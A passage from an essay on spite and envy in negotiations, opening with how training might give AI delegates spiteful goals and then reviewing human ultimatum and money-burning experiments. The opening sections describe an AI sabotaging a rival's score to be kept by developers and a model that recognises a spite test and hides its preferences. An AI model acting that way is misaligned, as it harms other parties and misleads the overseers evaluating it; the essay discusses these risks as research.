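Delegates in such a negotiation would be software, and they could become spiteful even if nobody they represent is. Macé and colleagues describe four ways training might produce spite in an AI system. One is like Ann's choice of a harsh delegate, except that the training process selects for harshness. If other systems can tell that an AI is willing to bear large losses in a conflict, they comply with more of its demands. Training that rewards the AI for its results would then favour a real taste for harming opponents, although no developer asked for one. Games like Chicken, in which each player does best to back down if the other is likely to stand firm, could create this pressure.

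Spite can also help an AI get selected, even if it doesn't influence how anyone else behaves. Suppose two systems score 5 and 6 on a shared task, and the developers keep whichever does better. The weaker system is kept if it gives up 0.5 of its own score to cut its rival's by 2, since it then leads by 4.5 to 4. If the developers judged each system by its own score alone, the same move would only hurt it. Selecting on relative performance therefore rewards a system for acting as though it had spite of s = 1 toward its competitors.

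Another route is learning from people who retaliate even when it does them no good, since a system may acquire their motive along with the behaviour. The fourth is poor generalization from training. For example, two agents may cooperate in training because each would punish a betrayal forever. As long as neither betrays the other, the punishment never happens, so training doesn't correct it, even though it is far too harsh. Macé and colleagues think human vengeance may have outgrown its original use as a deterrent in a similar way.

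They suggest matching changes to training: rewarding systems partly for benefiting others, replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, filtering the human examples, and searching for situations that provoke spite in order to penalize it. They concentrate on spite because an agent tends to preserve its preferences, so early changes might last even if the developers otherwise failed to give the AI its intended goals. They are not confident that this would work, because training might shape a system's early motives without any predictable effect on its final goals.

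Making an AI less spiteful could also backfire. If the AI shared human values, competitors who saw that it took no pleasure in their losses might make it worse offers. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be relatively small, because other agents may not know how spiteful the AI is or may have committed to a policy regardless. They also expect their measures to matter most when alignment has failed, in which case the AI receiving the worse offers would not be acting for humans anyway. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

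Their reply applies better to some routes to spite than to others. Spite works as a commitment device only if others can detect it, and Macé and colleagues note that in evolutionary models such preferences do not spread when they are unobserved. Visible spite gives the AI bargaining power, so training can favor it, and removing it gives up some of that power. Hidden spite gives no such advantage, but selection on relative scores, imitation and bad generalization can still produce it. The case for changing training is strongest for hidden spite, because removing it sacrifices no bargaining power.

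Developers would also need to recognize spite, and in 2023 Macé and colleagues still listed concrete tests as future work. Spite is hard to identify because a well-behaved AI should sometimes punish others to deter them. A language model that refuses an insulting offer in a bargaining game might be spiteful or envious, trying to secure better offers later, or reproducing what people do in the texts it learned from.

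The definitions of spite and envy suggest a more informative test. An experimenter could let the model give up some of its own payoff to destroy part of the payoff of a partner who has less than the model, has done nothing wrong and will never meet it again. Neither envy nor deterrence would give the model a reason to do this. A generally spiteful model would do it if it had to give up little enough, and varying that amount would allow the experimenter to measure its s. Letting the partner break a promise first would then distinguish vengefulness from general spite. The test could still miss a model that recognized the experiment and had reason to hide what it wanted.

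## What rejected offers reveal

A person's refusal of an insulting offer is as hard to interpret as a language model's. Economists have studied such refusals for more than forty years with the ultimatum game. An experimenter gives two strangers a sum of money, say $10, and one of them, the proposer, suggests how to divide it. If the other, the responder, accepts, each gets the proposed share; if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. In the standard version, neither player ever learns who the other is.

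A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, because her only alternative is getting nothing. A reputation for toughness wouldn't help her with a stranger she will not knowingly meet again. A selfish proposer who expects her to accept offers the smallest amount possible and keeps the rest.

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published the first experiment in 1982, using sums of 4 to 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, 7 of the 21 proposers offered an equal split, and the average offer was 37%. When the subjects played again a week later, the average fell to 32% and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

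Later experiments produced similar figures. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40.4% and an average rejection rate of 16.2%. The median sum to be divided was only $10. Average offers ranged from 26% in one Peruvian experiment to 51% in a Japanese one.

The 16% rejection rate understates people's readiness to reject a low offer, because proposers make few low offers. A newer meta-analysis, *Social preferences across different populations*, also puts the average offer at 40%, but finds that most responders reject offers of 20% or less. The offers themselves are poor evidence of generosity, because a selfish proposer who expects most people to refuse 20% has good reason to offer 40%.

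### The smallest share an envious person accepts

Let Ann propose a division of one unit, and let y be the share she offers Ben. If y is less than half, she is ahead of him by 1 − 2y. With envy of strength α, Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives the deal a value to Ben of

y − α(1 − 2y).

Rejecting leaves both with nothing, which he values at zero. He therefore rejects any share below

y = α/(1 + 2α).

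The threshold is 1/4 when α = 0.5, 1/3 when α = 1, and 4/9 when α = 4. It never exceeds 1/2, because an equal split leaves nothing to envy. Someone who refuses $2 out of $10 out of envy must have an α above 1/3.

Ben might instead refuse out of spite. If he is spiteful, he rejects any share below s/(1 + s), the same minimum as in the simple division, so he refuses $2 out of $10 when s is above 1/4. An observer therefore can't tell which motive he has from his refusal of a low offer.

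Responses to high offers would distinguish envy from spite, because envy never leads anyone to refuse more than half, while a person with s = 2 would refuse anything below two thirds. *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness* notes that students rarely reject offers above half, though some experiments with non-students have found such rejections. Spite would explain refusing 60% only if s were above 1.5, which is extreme. The responders may have had a different reason, such as not wanting to owe a stranger a favour.

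### What the proposer could have done

Ben may reject the offer for reasons other than envy or general spite. He may want to punish Ann for treating him unfairly, which is a form of vengefulness if he wants her to lose the money for its own sake. Or he may reject it out of self-respect, because taking the $2 would mean going along with an insult, whatever happens to Ann's $8. Experimenters have changed the game in ways that should affect these motives differently. The table gives the predictions for a low offer that Ben would reject in the ordinary game.

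| Ben's motive | A computer picks the division at random | Ann had no fairer option | Ann keeps her share if Ben rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Spite | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Punishing unfairness | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Self-respect | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

In 1995, Sally Blount ran a version of the experiment in which some responders faced a division chosen by another participant and others faced one drawn at random by a computer. Responders accepted unequal divisions more often when they came from the computer. Spite doesn't explain the change, because someone else still stood to get the larger share. Envy could explain part of it only if people compare chances as well as amounts, since a fair draw gives both people the same chance of coming out ahead. Punishment and self-respect both explain it, because a random draw isn't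 an insult.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, kept a human proposer but let him choose between only two divisions of 10 points. One always gave him 8 points and the responder 2. This division was rejected by 44% of responders when the alternative was 5 points each, 27% when it was 2 for the proposer and 8 for the responder, 18% when it was also 8–2, which left the proposer no real choice, and 9% when it was all 10 for the proposer.

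The envy and spite formulas each give 8–2 the same value in all four cases, because they depend only on the amounts people end up with. A responder who follows either formula would reject 8–2 in all four cases or in none. Most of the rejections when the alternative was 5–5 therefore need another explanation, and the obvious one is that the proposer had passed over an equal split. The 9% who rejected 8–2 even when it was the kinder of the two options are the best candidates for envy or spite in this experiment. They are about a fifth of those who rejected it when the proposer could have offered 5–5.

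The exact rates may not carry over to other settings, since *Reciprocal Motives* reports a similar game in which people behaved differently. To find out why, the experimenters added treatments in which they asked some responders to commit to an answer in advance and presented the game to others as a market exchange.

### Rejections that do not hurt the proposer

Unlike either experiment, the impunity game separates punishment from self-respect, because the proposer keeps his share even if the responder refuses hers. If she refuses $2 of $10, she loses $2 and the gap between them grows from $6 to $8. She still has a reason to refuse if she doesn't want to be party to an insult, but not if she wants to reduce the proposer's lead, make him poorer or punish him.

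Early results conflicted. Bolton and Zwick found in 1995 that responders hardly ever rejected unfair offers in the impunity game, while Yamagishi and colleagues found in 2009 that they did so about as often as in the ultimatum game. Yamagishi's group suggested that the difference came from wording, because Bolton and Zwick had not described the choice as accepting or rejecting. The offers also differed. Proposers make more unfair offers when a rejection can't reduce their own payoff, so responders in an impunity game may come to expect such offers and stop rejecting them. Yamagishi's group controlled the offers, but in ways that could have made responders doubt that a real person's money was at stake.

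Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, designed an experiment to avoid both problems. Human proposers made every offer, choosing between an equal split and an 80–20 split in their own favour. Only the responders knew which of the two games they were playing, so unfair offers were equally common in both. Each participant played 48 rounds with changing partners, and proposers learned nothing about rejections until the end, so responders could not use rejections to send a message. The experimenters kept the words "accept" and "reject".

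Responders rejected 33.3% of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game, so roughly four fifths of the rejections depended on the proposer losing money. Self-respect may explain the remaining fifth, though confusion or boredom over 48 rounds could have caused some of those rejections.

Responders rejected far fewer unfair offers in the impunity game, even though they reported more anger and envy at them. Their anger was still mild, averaging 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4. Sensors recorded the frowning muscles of four responders in each session, and frowning did not predict rejection. *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* reports evidence from other modified games that emotion alone can make people reject offers. Both findings can be true of different people, but most responders in the experiment by Buskens and colleagues rejected offers only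 when doing so achieved something.

Their aim is still unclear, since envy, spite and punishment all predict the drop. In the ultimatum game, responders whom a separate test had classed as prosocial showed the strongest brain response to unfair offers, in a part of the signal that researchers associate with violated expectations. In this group, the response also helped to predict rejection. These results fit punishment of unfairness better than general spite, which doesn't require an expectation of fair treatment.

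### Fair and unfair people who reject

A more direct way to identify a responder's motive is to see what she does in the dictator game, where she divides the money and the other person has to take what she gives. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, had the same people play this game and the ultimatum game with €20. They tested 754 adults representative of a city's population and 623 first-year university students. As responders, participants stated in advance which offers from €0 to €10 they would accept.

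About 45% of the adults and 19% of the students said they would reject anything less than an equal split. Of these strict responders, 70% of the adults and 72% of the students gave away half as dictators, so they followed the rule they enforced. But 17% of the adults and 15% of the students gave nothing. A purely selfish person would also give nothing, but would never refuse a positive offer. Brañas-Garza and colleagues call giving nothing while rejecting unequal offers an unequivocal symptom of competitive spite.

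It is unclear whether spite and envy are different things, because the two can lead to the same choices in both games. A person with strong envy and no dislike of being ahead keeps the whole €20 as dictator, and as responder he refuses even €8 out of €20 if his α is above 2. A spiteful person does the same if his s is between 2/3 and 1. To tell them apart, one would have to let them destroy a poorer person's money, which neither game allows.

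These figures still limit how common strong hostility of either kind could have been in the two samples. Multiplying the proportions gives about 8% of the city's adults and 3% of the students who refused every unequal offer and gave nothing themselves. This count misses weaker spite, since a person with s = 0.3 refuses €4 but accepts €6. Some of the 8% may also have been neither spiteful nor envious, because people can sincerely resent unfair treatment and still treat others unfairly when nobody can object.

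Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016), in *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, found that extraordinarily altruistic adults did not reject unfair offers more often than ordinary adults did. This casts doubt on the idea that concern for others motivates rejection, even where rejection enforces a fair norm.

### Fair offers from spiteful responders

If some responders are spiteful, their spite may keep offers fair. Patrick Forber and Rory Smead made an evolutionary argument of this kind in *The evolution of fairness through spite* (2014). In their model, individuals play a simplified ultimatum game, and those who do well leave more descendants who play the same way. The crucial assumption is negative assortment, meaning that individuals meet others unlike themselves more often than they would by chance.

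In an invented example, each person makes one offer to a partner and responds to one, and a low offer is 2 units out of 10. "Takers" make low offers and accept them. "Spoilers" make low offers and reject them. Two takers get 10 each from the two rounds, two spoilers get nothing, and when a spoiler meets a taker, the spoiler gets 8 and the taker 2. If the population is half takers and half spoilers and they meet at random, takers average 6 and spoilers 4, so spite dies out. But if three quarters of all meetings are between unlike types, spoilers average 6 and takers 4, because the spoilers' refusals mostly hurt takers rather than other spoilers.

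When enough responders are spoilers, who refuse low offers, even a proposer with no interest in fairness does better by offering half. Suppose he is dividing 10. If he offers half, he always gets 5. If he offers 2, he gets 8 when the responder accepts and nothing otherwise, so he averages only 4 when half the responders are spoilers. Offering half is better whenever more than 37.5% of responders refuse low offers.

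Forber and Smead found that fair play is more likely to evolve when unlike individuals tend to meet (negative assortment), but that spite evolves along with it. The argument needs a reason why unlike individuals would keep meeting, because families and close communities often bring similar individuals together. It also covers only how a disposition to reject low offers could have spread, not what people who have it feel or want. A responder who gets angry only at unfair treatment would deter low offers just as well as a spiteful one. The experiments by Blount and by Falk and colleagues suggest that most modern responders are closer to the angry type, since they are more willing to accept a low offer when the proposer was not to blame.

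The second half of the argument, that proposers offer more because they fear rejection, applies to any negotiation in which spiteful people can refuse a deal, and doesn't depend on evolution. Their spite benefits everyone else who receives an offer, as long as proposers can't tell who is spiteful and have to make everyone the same offer.

### From a few dollars to a year's income

In most of these experiments, a rejection costs the responder a few dollars. The envy formula predicts that the size of the total makes no difference, because the threshold α/(1 + 2α) is a share of the total. The spite formula predicts the same. If either formula described a stable value, a person who refuses 20% of $10 would also refuse 20% of $10 million.

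For a long time, the evidence seemed to show that responders keep rejecting unfair offers as the stakes rise. But Oosterbeek and colleagues found fewer rejections when sums were larger relative to national income. High-stakes experiments also provided few tests of whether responders would reject low offers, because proposers with a lot to lose rarely make them.

Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, dealt with this by nudging proposers toward low offers. They worked in eight villages in Meghalaya, in north-east India, with sums from 20 rupees (1.6 hours' pay) to 20,000 rupees (1,600 hours' pay). The median offer was 20%. As the stakes rose, responders became less likely to reject a given share, and the rejection rate approached zero at the highest stakes. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a summary of the experiment, reports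 that for the two largest sums, responders rejected more than a quarter of offers when about a month's income was at stake and one in 24 when about a year's income was.

When the stake was a month's income (2,000 rupees), a responder who refused a 20% offer gave up 400 rupees, or 32 hours' pay, to deprive a stranger of four times as much. At 20,000 rupees the same refusal would have cost 320 hours' pay, and almost nobody was willing to lose that much. Constant values of α or s cannot produce this pattern. It fits people who will give up some money to punish an insult, or to bring down someone who is ahead, but who will not give up proportionally more as the stakes rise.

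Rejection also depends on where and how experimenters ask. Henrich and Henrich, in *Fairness Without Punishment*, found that most of the villagers they tested on Yasawa Island in Fiji would accept an offer of zero. Refusing zero costs the responder nothing, so even slight envy or spite toward the proposer should lead to a refusal, unless some other consideration prevents it. In the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues, rejection rates were about 13 percentage points higher when responders had to state in advance what they would accept. A preference that changes this much with the procedure is a poor guide to what someone would want on reflection.

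The evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that most people's values would lead them to wreck a valuable agreement over unequal shares. It much more strongly supports the idea that people want to punish deliberate unfairness when they lose little by doing so. But it doesn't rule out a small hostile minority. With one rejection in 24, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends up to 21%, and even a rate of 1% would match the share of spoilants in Yudkowsky's example.

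Accepting a large unfair offer also doesn't prove that a person has stopped wanting the proposer to lose. In the ultimatum game, he can punish the proposer only by giving up his whole share. A villager who accepts 4,000 rupees might still give up 40 of them to make the proposer lose 160, as he might have done by rejecting an offer of 40 in a 200-rupee game, but the larger game doesn't give him that option. A delegate bargaining over many issues at once could make that trade, conceding a small part of a large share to do someone else a little harm.

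## Paying to punish and to destroy

To find out whether someone would pay a little to hurt a stranger, an experimenter has to offer the harm separately, at a stated price. For example, an experiment that charges 1 unit for 5 units of harm detects spite when s is above 0.2, and envy of people who are better off when α is above 0.25.

### Punishing free-riders and contributors

In 2002 Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, an experiment with 240 students in groups of four. Each student started a round with 20 units and could keep them or put them into a common project. Every unit contributed paid 0.4 to each member, so the group received 1.6 in total but the contributor got back only 0.4. If three members contributed everything and the fourth nothing, the three finished with 24 each and the free-rider with 44. The members then saw what everyone had contributed,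 and each could pay 1 unit to reduce another member's earnings by 3. No two students met more than once, so a punisher could not profit if the free-rider contributed more later.

Over six rounds, 84% of the students punished somebody at least once. In about three quarters of the punishments, an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. General spite with s above 1/3 would explain why students paid that price, but not whom they punished, because a spiteful person gains as much from a contributor's loss as from a free-rider's. Envy fits the pattern better, since free-riders end up richer, and so does a wish to punish them for exploiting the group.

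Some people do punish contributors. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter studied 1,120 participants in 16 cities, who played a similar game with the same price for punishing but stayed in one group for ten rounds. They called punishment antisocial when the person punished had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Antisocial punishment was rare in Boston and common in Athens and Muscat. When participants could punish each other, they contributed an average of 18 of their 20 units in Boston and fewer than 6 in Athens.

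Envy cannot explain antisocial punishment. If Ann contributes 5 and Ben 20, she finishes the round 15 units ahead of him, so she has no reason to envy him. Spite or revenge could explain it. A free-rider who has lost money to an unknown punisher may suspect the biggest contributors, and in most cities, participants punished contributors more after being punished themselves. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of experiments on destructive behaviour, mentions another motive from this literature, which is the status that antisocial punishment can win.

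Because of these mixed motives, Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, excluded games with a single stage of punishment from their statistical summary of 95 studies. They kept games in which people could also punish their punishers, and participants in those games used about 14% of their chances to reduce someone's income. The gap between Boston and Athens makes it unlikely that the same fraction of people punishes contributors everywhere. Herrmann and colleagues found more punishment of contributors where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak.

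### Burning other people's money

In other experiments, no one has done anything to punish. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four and let them earn money by betting. Two members of each group, chosen by alphabetical order, could bet more in each round and then received a gift as well. They had about £11 on average when the betting ended, and the other two had about £6. Everyone could then pay to "eliminate" the others' money, at between 2p and 25p per pound depending on the session.

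Of these subjects, 62.5% paid to destroy others' money, and the average person lost 48.7% of their earnings this way. The price had no detectable effect on whether people burned money. The average amount burned changed only at 25p, where it fell from about £5.60 to £3.10. If s were constant, a person would burn as much as possible when the price was below s and nothing when it was above, so the number of burners should have fallen as the price rose. Most burners therefore don't seem to have been trading their own money for others' losses at a fixed rate.

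Most burners burned at least as much from the richest of the other three players as from the next richest, and so on down. When someone received a gift, the amount that poorer players burned from them rose by roughly the value of the gift. This looks like envy combined with resentment of an unfair procedure. Among burners who had received gifts themselves, about 15% burned at least as much from the poorer players as from the other rich one. They are better candidates for spite, but they may have been retaliating in advance against people they expected to burn them.

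Zizzo and Oswald acknowledge that such expectations make their results hard to interpret. The payment rules could also have been a problem. They raised any negative final balance to zero, so a person who expected to lose everything could burn for free. More than a quarter of burners had a negative balance before this adjustment, but they had burned only slightly more than other burners.

In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo reduced the role of expectations by carrying out only one randomly chosen player's decisions, so anyone whose decision counted was safe from everyone else's. Almost half the subjects still burned money, destroying about 23% of the others' earnings, so fear does not account for most of the burning. Three quarters of the subjects again burned more of richer people's money, which points to inequality as the main motive.

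### Destroying money in secret

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, also removed inequality by giving both players the same expected earnings, and they made destruction free. Forty students at Tilburg University evaluated magazine advertisements for pay, and after each round they could destroy up to €0.80 of a partner's income. Partners stayed together for eight or ten rounds. In the open version, each could see how much the other had destroyed. In the hidden version, a random draw also destroyed up to €1.60, so a victim usually couldn't tell how much of the damage was deliberate.

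Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. Students who had earned less than they could expect their partner to have did not destroy more, which counts against envy as the motive. In both versions destruction jumped in the final round, when nobody could retaliate. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that fear of retaliation, rather than kindness, had kept it low in the open version. The exact rates are uncertain because the study had only 20 pairs of students. Destruction was also free, so even slight spite would have been enough to motivate it.

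*The moral costs of nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009) used a single-round version in which people paid to do harm and victims had no chance to retaliate. According to Jeon and Mago, destroying money cost a fifth of the damage done, and 10% of subjects did it when the harm was open, compared with 25.8% when it was hidden. Since retaliation was impossible either way, hiding the harm probably spared subjects shame. If so, the open version understates how many people want to do harm, which matters for a delegate that acts on a person's wishes rather than on how they behave when others can see.

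Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, ran open and hidden versions of the experiment with 300 Czech and Slovak students and found no significant difference between them. The sample was large enough to have a 93% chance of detecting a difference as large as Abbink and Herrmann's. Only 8.6% of the students burned money, although doing so was free.

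### Fear, boredom and small sums

People who destroy others' money often expect to lose their own. In Abbink and Herrmann's hidden version, 56.3% of the destroyers expected their partner to destroy too, and in the open version 85.7% did. About 11% of all subjects in the hidden version, and between 1% and 2% in the open one, destroyed money without expecting their partner to do the same. These expectations are imperfect evidence that fear motivated the destroyers, because a spiteful person may assume that others are spiteful too.

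In a cleaner test, only one of the two players can destroy the other's earnings. Jeon and Mago describe a game by Abbink and de Haan in which players build up earnings over several rounds and can pay to wipe out the other's, which also leaves the victim unable to strike back. When both players had this power, 77.8% used it, but nobody did when only one player had it. In a simpler game by Simunovic and colleagues, about half of the players struck when both could, compared with 4% when only one could. When the game offered a purely defensive option, most of the players who would otherwise have struck chose it.

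Fear doesn't explain every case. Kessler and colleagues found that 15.5% of players destroyed when only they had the power to, and Chowdhury and colleagues found that about 11% of Americans did so when they knew nothing about the other person and could destroy for free. Some of these people may have been spiteful, and others careless, curious or bored.

Boredom seems to matter. Müller and colleagues found that destruction fell significantly when subjects had something else to do at the same time. It fell almost to zero when the instructions described the money as the group's common property. Yet Abbink and Sadrieh's students, who had a long and tedious job to do between decisions, still destroyed money often in the hidden version.

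Through that job, the students had also worked for what they could lose. In many other experiments the experimenter hands out the money, and people may feel freer to destroy a windfall. Across the studies that Karakostas and colleagues combined, subjects chose to destroy money about 11 percentage points more often when it was unearned, though they did not destroy a larger proportion of it.

Subjects may take the option to destroy money as an invitation to use it. Zizzo and Oswald encouraged theirs to spend at least ten minutes trying out different eliminations before deciding. But if people destroyed money mainly to please the experimenter, they should do it more when the experimenter is watching. In an experiment by Vorlaufer with 480 people in rural Namibia, also described by Jeon and Mago, 15.8% destroyed money when they had to tell the experimenter their decision in person, compared with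 29.8% when their decision was hidden only from the other participants. When the experimenter couldn't identify them either, the rate was 19.4%, so hiding decisions from the experimenter as well did not increase destruction.

Karakostas and colleagues found that destruction was about 15 percentage points higher in field experiments than in laboratory ones after allowing for other differences, so laboratory studies do not seem to overstate the behaviour overall. They also found no sign that journals favoured studies with more destruction. On average, participants destroyed something in about 30% of the cases where they could, but the rate ranged from 14% in games with counter-punishment to 60% in games where two players take turns stealing from each other.

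The small sums are a more serious limitation. The students in Staněk and colleagues' experiment each had 60 Czech crowns (about €2.30) and could destroy half of their partner's. Masclet and Rebière found that using real rather than imaginary money reduced destruction only slightly, but they did not test sums large enough to change anyone's life. No experiment in Jeon and Mago's review had stakes comparable to those of the ultimatum games in Meghalaya, where responders almost stopped rejecting offers once a year's income was at stake.

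The price of destruction is also low. In almost all of these experiments, destroyers lose less than their victims do, usually much less, so their choices can reveal an s of 0.02 or 0.2 but not an s above 1. Only parties with an s above 1 would rather wreck an even division than accept it, and these experiments give hardly any information about how many such parties there are.

### Sorting people into types

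A single decision to destroy money is also weak evidence of whether a person would do it again, or to someone else. Staněk and colleagues therefore asked each student to make several decisions. Besides playing the ordinary game, the students chose what to do to a new partner if he had burned money and if he had not. In another part, they had 30 crowns and could burn half of the 60 crowns belonging to someone who had no power over them. The table shows how these choices distinguish four types of student, and how many students belonged to each.

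| Type | Burns if the partner burned | Burns if the partner did not | Burns a richer, powerless person's money | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | No | No | No | 45.3% |
| Reciprocal | Yes | No | No | 45% |
| Inequality-averse | Yes | No | Yes | 6% |
| Spiteful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.7% |

The remaining 2% made inconsistent choices. Burning cost nothing, so the spiteful row should include anyone with an s above zero who was willing to act on it. It also includes status-seekers, because Staněk and colleagues did not try to separate people who enjoy harming others from people who enjoy beating them. A purely envious person would most likely fall into the inequality-averse row, because he would like to see a richer partner lose money but has no reason to burn the money of a peaceful partner who has as much as he does.

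The 1.7% is five people, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 4%. These five scored lower than the others on an empathy questionnaire, which suggests that they weren't choosing at random. Asking people to answer in advance for each thing the other person might do may have inflated the number slightly, because Karakostas and colleagues find more destruction with this method.

Requiring three hostile choices in a row probably explains much of the gap between this figure and the 11% to 15.5% in the one-sided games. A student who burned at random half the time would count as a destroyer in half of all single decisions, but would make three hostile choices in a row only one time in eight. But the requirement also excludes a mildly spiteful person who held back once.

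Other methods measure how strong the hostility is. In 2015 the economist Rudolf Kerschbamer published a test in which people choose repeatedly between an equal division and an unequal one. The unequal division puts the chooser ahead in half of the choices and behind in the rest. Her own payoff changes step by step, and the point where she switches shows how much she would give up to help or hurt the other person. A chooser is envious if she pays to hurt the other person only when behind, and spiteful if she does so in both positions.

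Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk made a similar comparison in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (2019), testing the same 174 Swiss students twice, three months apart. A statistical model sorted the students into three types, which were stable across the two tests. Roughly 40% were strongly altruistic and 50% moderately so. The other 10% disliked being behind and would pay to reduce the income of someone who was ahead of them. No generally spiteful type emerged. Fehr, Epper and Senn also found three groups in a broad sample of the Swiss population: inequality-averse, altruistic and mainly selfish.

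These models sort people into a few large groups, so they would probably assign a spiteful 1% to the larger group it most resembled. Their results are therefore better evidence about envy than about spite. Together with the 6% in Staněk and colleagues' table, they suggest that between one person in twenty and one in ten will reduce a better-off stranger's income when doing so costs little or nothing. A reasonable estimate for spite toward strangers in general is one or two students in a hundred, but nobody has shown that this holds for humanity as a whole.

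Envy may be more common when people react to a proposal than when they take the initiative. Guha reports that half the subjects in Beckman and colleagues' experiment opposed changes that would have made others better off and nobody worse off. Voting against a stranger's gain may feel less hostile than destroying what the stranger already has, though both leave the stranger with less.

### Hostility toward wrongdoers and outsiders

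Many of the 45% in the reciprocal row may be vengeful, though they are not spiteful in general. When they decided how to treat a partner who had burned money, they could not change his choice and would not deal with him again, so burning his money in return deterred nobody and earned them nothing. Macé and colleagues would call the students vengeful if they wanted his loss for its own sake. That would include a student who simply thought that people who burn money should lose the same amount.

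Macé and colleagues judge that a general wish to do others large harm is rare, while a wish to punish wrongdoing is found everywhere. The order of these figures fits that judgement, but the experiments support the claim about punishment more firmly. Most participants in Fehr and Gächter's game punished someone. The claim that a wish to do large harm is rare remains an extrapolation from small sums, because the worst anyone in these experiments could do to a blameless stranger was to destroy a little money. Macé and colleagues also point out that researchers dispute how well laboratory punishment by uninvolved third parties reflects everyday life.

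They place hostility toward other groups between the two. They consider a wish to do large harm to outsiders more widespread than general spite, and think it played a large part in historical genocides. The experiments in Jeon and Mago's review also suggest more spite toward outsiders. Mill and Morgan found that Americans were more spiteful to political opponents, and that this was clearest in how Clinton voters treated Trump supporters. Trump voters were more spiteful overall, but not toward one side in particular. When Simunovic and colleagues assigned people to arbitrary groups, membership made no significant difference, so a group label alone does not seem to be enough to increase spite.

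This hostility also depends on what other people are doing. Bauer and colleagues studied adolescents in eastern Slovakia who could destroy money belonging to someone from their own ethnic group or from the Roma minority. After seeing their peers destroy money, they were more than twice as likely to do the same if the victim was Roma. When their peers were peaceful, the discrimination almost disappeared. In later experiments with more than 10,000 people, Bauer and colleagues found that destruction rose from about 4% to 13% when people decided in a group and nobody could trace the choice to one person.

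Hardship has a similar effect. Prediger and colleagues compared herders in southern Namibia whose pastures differed in quality but whose culture and politics were much the same. On the poorer land, 40% paid to destroy another herder's money, against 23.3% on the better land. Among herders who did not expect their own money to be destroyed, the rates were 22% on the poorer land and 7% on the better. A rate measured in one place and year is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in another, and no single figure can be given for the share of spiteful delegates in a negotiation that includes everyone.

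### Groups too small for an experiment to find

Yudkowsky's example assumed that spoilants were 1% of the population, which is within the range for spiteful students. But spoilants want to create Hell for everyone else, while the five students in Staněk and colleagues' experiment took a little over a euro from a stranger. Nothing in their choices suggests that they want anyone tortured. If they value each further loss less than the one before, they may not want the stranger to lose any more than that. Small amounts of spite look fairly common in the experiments, but the number of people with extreme wishes is still unknown.

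Larger samples would not easily rule out rare cases of extreme malice. If an experiment with n people finds no one of a certain type, the 95% confidence interval for that type's frequency has an upper limit of about 3/n. Suppose that all 24,086 participants in Karakostas and colleagues' studies had taken a perfect test for extreme malice and none had shown any. The true rate could still be one in 8,000, or about a million people worldwide. To bring the limit down to one in a million, an experimenter would have to test three million people and find none. Evidence of this kind therefore can't show that a rule is safe if one veto, or one fanatic in a million, is enough to make it fail.

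Tiny amounts of spite could also block an agreement among a million parties, but only if each person's spite adds up across everyone they feel it toward. Participants in the experiments usually face one partner or a small group, so the results provide almost no evidence on whether it does.

The numbers are better evidence about the much larger group who retaliate. Staněk and colleagues' experiment had 27 reciprocal students for every spiteful one, and most of those who burned money in the ordinary game were not spiteful. A few hostile delegates could have a similar effect in a negotiation if the others came to expect harm and want harm in return. Accurate information about one another would at least keep delegates from mistaking peaceful parties for hostile ones. A fallback that rules out deliberate harm would remove most of the reason for fear, as the defensive option did for most people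 who would otherwise have struck first.

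## The case for giving antisocial preferences no weight

No experiment can rule out that a few people want terrible things for everyone else, so the designers of a negotiation might want a way to handle such wishes that works however many people have them. The economist John Harsanyi's essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) proposes ignoring these wishes. Sen and Williams reprinted it in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), alongside papers that mostly criticize his kind of theory.

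Harsanyi, a utilitarian, held that the best outcome is the one with the highest total of satisfied preferences, counting everyone's equally. But before adding up the preferences, he would correct those that rest on error or passion, then exclude any that were still hostile.

### Correcting error and passion

Harsanyi judges what is good for a person by that person's own wants, a principle he calls preference autonomy. People can still want things that are bad for them, so he separates manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are those people show in their behaviour, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a frame of mind that favours rational choice. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is similar but puts more emphasis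 on hearing new arguments and on self-knowledge.

Some hostility would not survive this treatment. If Ann wants Ben punished for a theft he did not commit, the facts are enough to change her mind, and if she is only furious with him, she may just need to calm down. In Arbital's examples, the avenger has a change of mind after a talk about what revenge does to civilizations, and the campaigner against green shoes does after seeing a printout of their own emotions.

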